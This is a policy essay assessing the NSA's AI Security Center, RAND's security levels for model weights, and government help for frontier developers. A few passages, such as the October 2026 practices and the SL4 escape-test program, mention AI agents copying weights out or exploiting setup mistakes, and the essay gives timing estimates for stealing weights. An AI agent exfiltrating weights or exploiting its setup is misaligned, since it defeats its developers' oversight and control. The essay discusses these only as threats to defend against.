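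Supporters believed that few people knew more than Nakasone about how foreign intelligence services steal American technology, and that a company with valuable model weights needed such advice. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the choice and Nakasone's standing among security experts. Snowden called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said it made sense if the biggest use of AI was going to be mass surveillance.

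Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone had given the NSA access to OpenAI's data, and none has become public since. A board member with friends at the NSA can get both the agency and the company to take a warning seriously. Those friendships could also make the NSA more willing to listen to OpenAI than to a smaller competitor. Federal law barred Nakasone, as a retired four-star general, from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, but allowed him to serve on OpenAI's board.

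The Anthropic engineers at the NSA may learn which of their model's abilities the agency values most, and NSA staff may learn things about the model that the company would not normally tell a customer. Both sides benefit from this, but it makes it harder for either to criticize the other.

### The case for combining the roles

A purely defensive agency would not read foreign hackers' messages, so it could not warn a laboratory that they had started looking for a way in. Staff who break into networks also know which defenses stop them. These are the best arguments for keeping offense and defense in one agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies, is similarly part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

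Another argument is that the NSA has a selfish reason to help Anthropic guard the weights of Mythos, because the agency depends on the model. If Chinese spies stole it, they could study the tool that the NSA uses against Chinese networks and learn what it tends to find or miss. But this reason is much weaker for a company whose models the NSA does not use, and it does not extend to flaws that also exist in foreign models.

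In December 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, a panel appointed by President Barack Obama urged the government not to undermine encryption standards and recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016.

The need for warnings justifies less than the NSA's supporters sometimes suggest. For warnings to work, the people who collect intelligence must share it with cybersecurity staff, but those staff need not test products for military buyers or work alongside hackers who use the products. The warnings could also come through other agencies, though probably more slowly. Trump's June memorandum told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers, as DiMolfetta reported.

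### Safeguards and oversight

Several rules limit what the NSA can do with a developer's information. The law bars it from entering American networks, so it cannot simply use a reported flaw to break into the developer's servers. Non-disclosure agreements restrict what it may pass on. According to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" what AI models produce so that the agency stays within the law. His promise covers only legality, and the law may allow the NSA to use a developer's secret against a foreign target.

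When Congress wrote the center into law, it did not require a barrier between the center and the NSA's hackers. Banks often have such barriers to keep employees who advise a company on a merger from tipping off the bank's traders. The NSA may have similar internal rules, but it has not published any for the center. Publishing such rules would do little harm, since a rule about who may read a developer's report reveals nothing about any operation.

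The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can demand classified details, including how it handled a particular flaw. The NSA also has an inspector general, who investigates complaints and reports to Congress. Both can look into abuses hidden from outsiders. But they usually act after the event, and a developer may not know it has anything to complain about. If a developer reported a flaw and the NSA quietly exploited it in a foreign system, the developer would probably never find out.

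## How useful is the center to frontier developers?

The center's published advice would help a frontier developer keep out criminals, but it covers only part of what experts think necessary to stop state hackers. The center could probably help more in private, by warning developers and helping them vet staff, because the NSA has information that no company has. It is hard to tell how often it does this, because the NSA keeps the center's budget, staff numbers and partners secret, and no frontier developer seems to have published an assessment of the center's help.

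### Staff, leadership and budget

On its web page about the center, the NSA claims "technically superior" talent but gives no staff numbers or budget. The US government publishes its total spending on intelligence but not the NSA's share, so outsiders cannot estimate the center's size well. The center's tasks have grown to include writing guidance, forming partnerships with AI companies, receiving incident reports and supplying experts to the military's task force on secret networks. Public information is consistent with a staff of 20, which probably could not manage all of this, or a staff of 200, which might.

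*Tahira Mammen*, a profile from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, lists Mammen as the center's acting chief since December 2023. She is a mathematician who joined the NSA in 2005, spent more than a decade in computer network operations and then ran cybersecurity at the agency's Texas site. That background suits the job because she should know how state hackers work. INSA describes her role as driving the NSA's own adoption of secure AI, so the center spends some of its time on the agency's needs rather than developers'. It is unclear whether she still leads the center, or why it had only an acting chief.

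According to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*, the NSA went almost a year without settled leadership, and thousands of career staff left after the Trump administration pressed it to shrink. The Cybersecurity Directorate, which oversees the center, had no permanent chief for about a year, until the agency chose David Imbordino in mid-2026. The agency also chose Bruce Jones to head the CCC, which houses the center. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of the people who left had worked on AI security.

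### How many developers it reaches

Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, said in May 2026 that the CCC was working with 1,900 private entities, The Record reported. That is more than twice the 2023 figure, but it still includes no separate count of AI companies. The world has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, several of them Chinese, so the total would be almost the same whether the center worked with every American one or with none.

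According to ExecutiveGov, the talks with developers that the NSA confirmed in August 2026 were about testing and acquiring models. They may not have covered protection from spies.

Even a list of the center's partners would not show how much it helps them. One phone call that prevented a theft would help a developer more than years of briefings, but the center and the developer would both have good reasons not to disclose it.

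### What it takes to stop a state

The best available yardstick for the center's guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. It used their answers to define five security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. The last column of this table compares these levels with the center's April 2024 guidance.

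| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a requirement | Closest advice in the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins with more than a password | Logins that resist phishing |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices | Encrypted weights, with the keys in secure hardware |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard | Interfaces that return only what a task needs; two-person control |
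| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A limit, built into the hardware, on data leaving the weight servers | Isolated storage, but no figure for outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in production | Some protection against leaks such as electromagnetic signals |

RAND calls its lists benchmarks and does not intend them as a standard companies must meet. The experts largely agreed on the lower two levels but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer may therefore be safe without meeting every SL4 item, or unsafe despite meeting them all.

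### How long would a theft take?

An example shows why RAND's experts paid so much attention to outgoing data. If a model's weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and an intruder can send out 100 megabits per second, a speed many home connections reach, copying the weights takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. An intruder who starts at 8 p.m. on Friday would finish at about 6 p.m. on Saturday, before the security team is back at work.

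The intruder could save time by compressing the weights before sending them. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. Compressing the weights to 4 bits leaves only a quarter as much data to move, which takes less than six hours. RAND therefore advises developers to assume, when setting limits, that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole.

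For SL4, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves the weight servers each year at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights, which is 50 gigabytes in this illustration. Stealing the whole model would then take 20 years and stealing the compressed copy would take five, and by then the model would be badly out of date. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a cable that cannot carry more data, so that even an intruder who controls all the software cannot raise it.

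The limit could also restrict legitimate use. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 137 megabytes a day. If an average answer takes up two kilobytes, the servers could send roughly 68,000 answers a day, far too few for a popular chatbot. The developer could run many copies of the model, each with its own limit, but a thief who reached several copies could take a different part from each. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some called incredibly useful and compatible with normal business and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND gives 5% as an example and says that setting the right threshold needs more research.

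A limit on traffic does nothing against distillation at a normal pace, because the rival collects answers that the developer meant to send.

### Where the published advice falls short

The 2024 guidance includes some measures from RAND's higher levels, such as isolating the weights and removing unneeded communications hardware, but it leaves out much of what makes SL4 demanding. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes four independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state-level hackers. Under the benchmark, developers also check that the isolation works by placing beside the weights a program that constantly tries to escape.

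Frontier developers need these and have to get them elsewhere, but it would be unfair to blame the center for leaving them out of advice for hospitals and military suppliers.

The October 2026 practices come closer. They call for developers to let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) adds that developers should design their controls expecting that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. A spy who takes over an agent's account would have to go through the same gateway.

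RAND has since extended its work to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. The center's public advice offers even less on this kind of theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five more security levels for protecting them. An insight might leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting network bandwidth would not contain it. Protecting insights depends much more on whom a company hires and who talks to whom.

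In 2025 Congress ordered guidance on theft by foreign states, and some of these gaps may close when the center publishes it. They may already have closed if a few developers have received the guidance in secret.

### What developers have reached by 2026

Developers publish little about how secure they are. Google DeepMind's safety policy has referred to RAND's security levels since early 2025, but aiming for a level doesn't show that the company has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, including early limits on outgoing bandwidth. The controls were meant to stop criminals and many kinds of insider, and Anthropic's policy expressly excluded state programs that specifically target the company. That puts the goal at roughly RAND's SL3. This account also rests on Anthropic's own word, and the company has commercial reasons to look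 secure.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of how to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They lead a nonprofit task force with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on preparations that take years, such as buildings and chips. The task force assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

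Under the draft, a developer would keep its weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would be in a single building, and large amounts of data would move between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model at several distant sites. They also find that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and the makers of such chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

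So the strongest public claim by a developer concerns attackers much weaker than those the center was set up to address. This makes the right kind of outside help more valuable.

### What the government knows that developers don't

Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that plans its defenses from published cases will therefore underestimate what states can do. The NSA can see more of these attacks than a company can, and it carries out similar operations itself. If the center told a developer that attackers were using a particular technique, the developer would know to spend money on stopping it.

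Developers also have trouble vetting staff. A company can check references and criminal records, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. The draft SL5 standard sets out five tiers of vetting and describes them as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. It leaves open whether they are enough or whether the government has to take part. Trump's June 2026 memorandum says partnerships may include help with vetting, but the center may not be the natural office for it, since the FBI leads on catching spies inside the United States.

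Some of the NSA's help has come through technical standards. The draft SL5 standard uses the agency's "Rule of Two", which requires data to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It also uses an NSA specification for shielded equipment racks. Both came from the NSA's long experience with classified systems, not from the center.

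There is better evidence that the center's own staff contributed to RAND's work. RAND's *AI Security* (2024) lists Tara Michels, the center's research lead, on a panel with Sella Nevo, the first author of *Securing AI Model Weights*. In that report, RAND thanks a Tara Michels-Clark, presumably the same person, for her insights. Developers who use the security levels may therefore benefit a little from the center without dealing with it. But RAND also thanks people from Anthropic, Google and other companies, so the size of her contribution is impossible to tell.

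### What developers and observers say

Public praise for the center comes mostly from the NSA. Turner placed the center and the CCC at the forefront of the agency's work, but he was speaking for the agency at a conference and gave no example of a developer the center had helped.

Developers have said more about the support they want from intelligence agencies than about the support they receive. In its March 2025 submission to the White House consultation on an AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified channels for AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to share threat intelligence. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry and new security standards for AI infrastructure. The requests suggest that a leading developer found the existing arrangements insufficient eighteen months after the center opened, but they concerned intelligence agencies in general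 and did not assess the center itself. Anthropic also has an interest in free protection for its models, and clearances make it easier to sell to the government.

The people who helped with the draft SL5 standard include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not mean endorsement. Still, senior security staff at two competing developers thought it worth their time to help a private group design protection against attacks by states. They may have done so because the center offered nothing comparable, or because a private group can work faster and more openly with competitors. The draft also mentions "government partners" without naming them, so the center could have been involved.

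Journalists have mostly judged the testing program rather than the center. In Semafor's *View*, the columnist argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the real use of the testing framework is to give the government a head start on what is coming. If he is right, developers teach the government more than they learn from it, at least about their own models. His argument applies much less to threat intelligence, where the NSA has the better information.

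### Is the advice too general?

The center's guidance gives few numbers, whereas RAND's benchmarks give several. Numbers help a developer because its engineers can check them and its managers can budget for them.

General advice has advantages too. RAND notes that a very prescriptive framework may draw attention away from what a particular organization needs, and that its own numbers will require correction. If the center published exactly which defenses stop the best state hackers, those hackers would read it too. The center can avoid this by giving developers exact advice in private. The complaint that its advice is too general is fair for the public documents, but outsiders can't tell whether it also applies to what the center says privately.

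### Is the intelligence too slow or too secret?

Anthropic's request for classified channels and Brianna Rosen's later remark about classified threat assessments both imply that developers were getting too little classified intelligence, or getting it too slowly. Neither Anthropic nor Rosen gave an example of a warning that arrived too late, though a company would rarely want to publicize one.

The NSA would presumably reply that the CCC already shares information without requiring clearances. That works well for a malicious web address but less well for advice that is expensive to follow. If the center advises a developer to rebuild a data center but cannot explain why, the developer's managers may reasonably hesitate.

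### Overlap with CISA and CAISSI

A frontier developer in the United States has at least three government bodies to deal with on security. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) described CAISSI, under its earlier name, as the industry's "primary liaison" within the government for testing and research on commercial AI. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has divided AI security into securing models, using AI for defense, and managing risks to data and governance, and said that CISA would "have a foot in every single one" (*From AI to 6G*, ExecutiveGov, 2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for another body, a center led by the Department of Homeland Security for sharing information on AI threats.

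Some members of Congress also look to CISA first. On 4 June 2026, a House subcommittee heard from witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, called CISA's part in Trump's testing order "a central oversight question" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His subcommittee oversees CISA and not the NSA, so his emphasis is hardly a criticism of the center.

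The overlap takes up developers' time, because one serious incident with an agent can involve reporting to all three bodies. A small security team would rather spend that time dealing with the incident.

The three bodies have different strengths. CAISI has experience testing models, CISA works with power companies and hospitals, and the center can draw on foreign intelligence. They have also written advice together. Some overlap may be useful if one of them weakens. CISA has already had deep staff cuts, and its new strategy does not identify which services will get fewer resources, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). A developer would be unwise to rely on CISA alone until that becomes clear. The most practical remedy for the overlap would be a single form and point of contact, with the agencies passing reports among themselves.

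### Proposals for reform

Anthropic's proposal for faster clearances would give laboratories staff the center could speak freely with. A cleared security engineer could learn which group is trying to steal the model weights and how the NSA knows. She could not share this with uncleared colleagues, so she would have to give them instructions based on it without explaining why. She would also need a secure room to read the material. The draft SL5 standard would already have developers build to much the same specification, so the extra cost might be small for a company that follows it.

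Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to bring the government into vetting: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal authority. Classified contracts would probably be the quickest, because the rules already exist, but they would protect only developers that sell to the government. A developer that did not want military customers would have to use one of the other two.

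The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants a "national AI security sprint" over two to three years to make SL5 possible. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it and coordinate with the NSA, the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy Departments and others. This might reduce overlap by putting someone in charge, but it would also make the NSA one participant among many. IFP believes that each of its recommended steps would be worth taking even without the sprint.

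*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes much further. It calls for binding regulation and presents the industry as unable to police itself. Within six months, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the developers, as bank examiners do in large banks. The plan could give the center more influence, because knowledge of state hackers would be useful in deciding which safeguards to make compulsory. But developers might tell the center less if they thought discussing a weakness frankly could lead to a penalty.

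The Senate's proposed test-bed would also expand the center's work to include research on companies' models. A shortage of staff would hinder any expansion. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for every frontier developer to employ at least ten specialists with experience of state-level hacking, in both attack and defense. The NSA is one of the few places where Americans can get that experience, and AI companies can usually pay far more than the government. If developers follow RAND's advice, some of the specialists they hire will probably come from the NSA.
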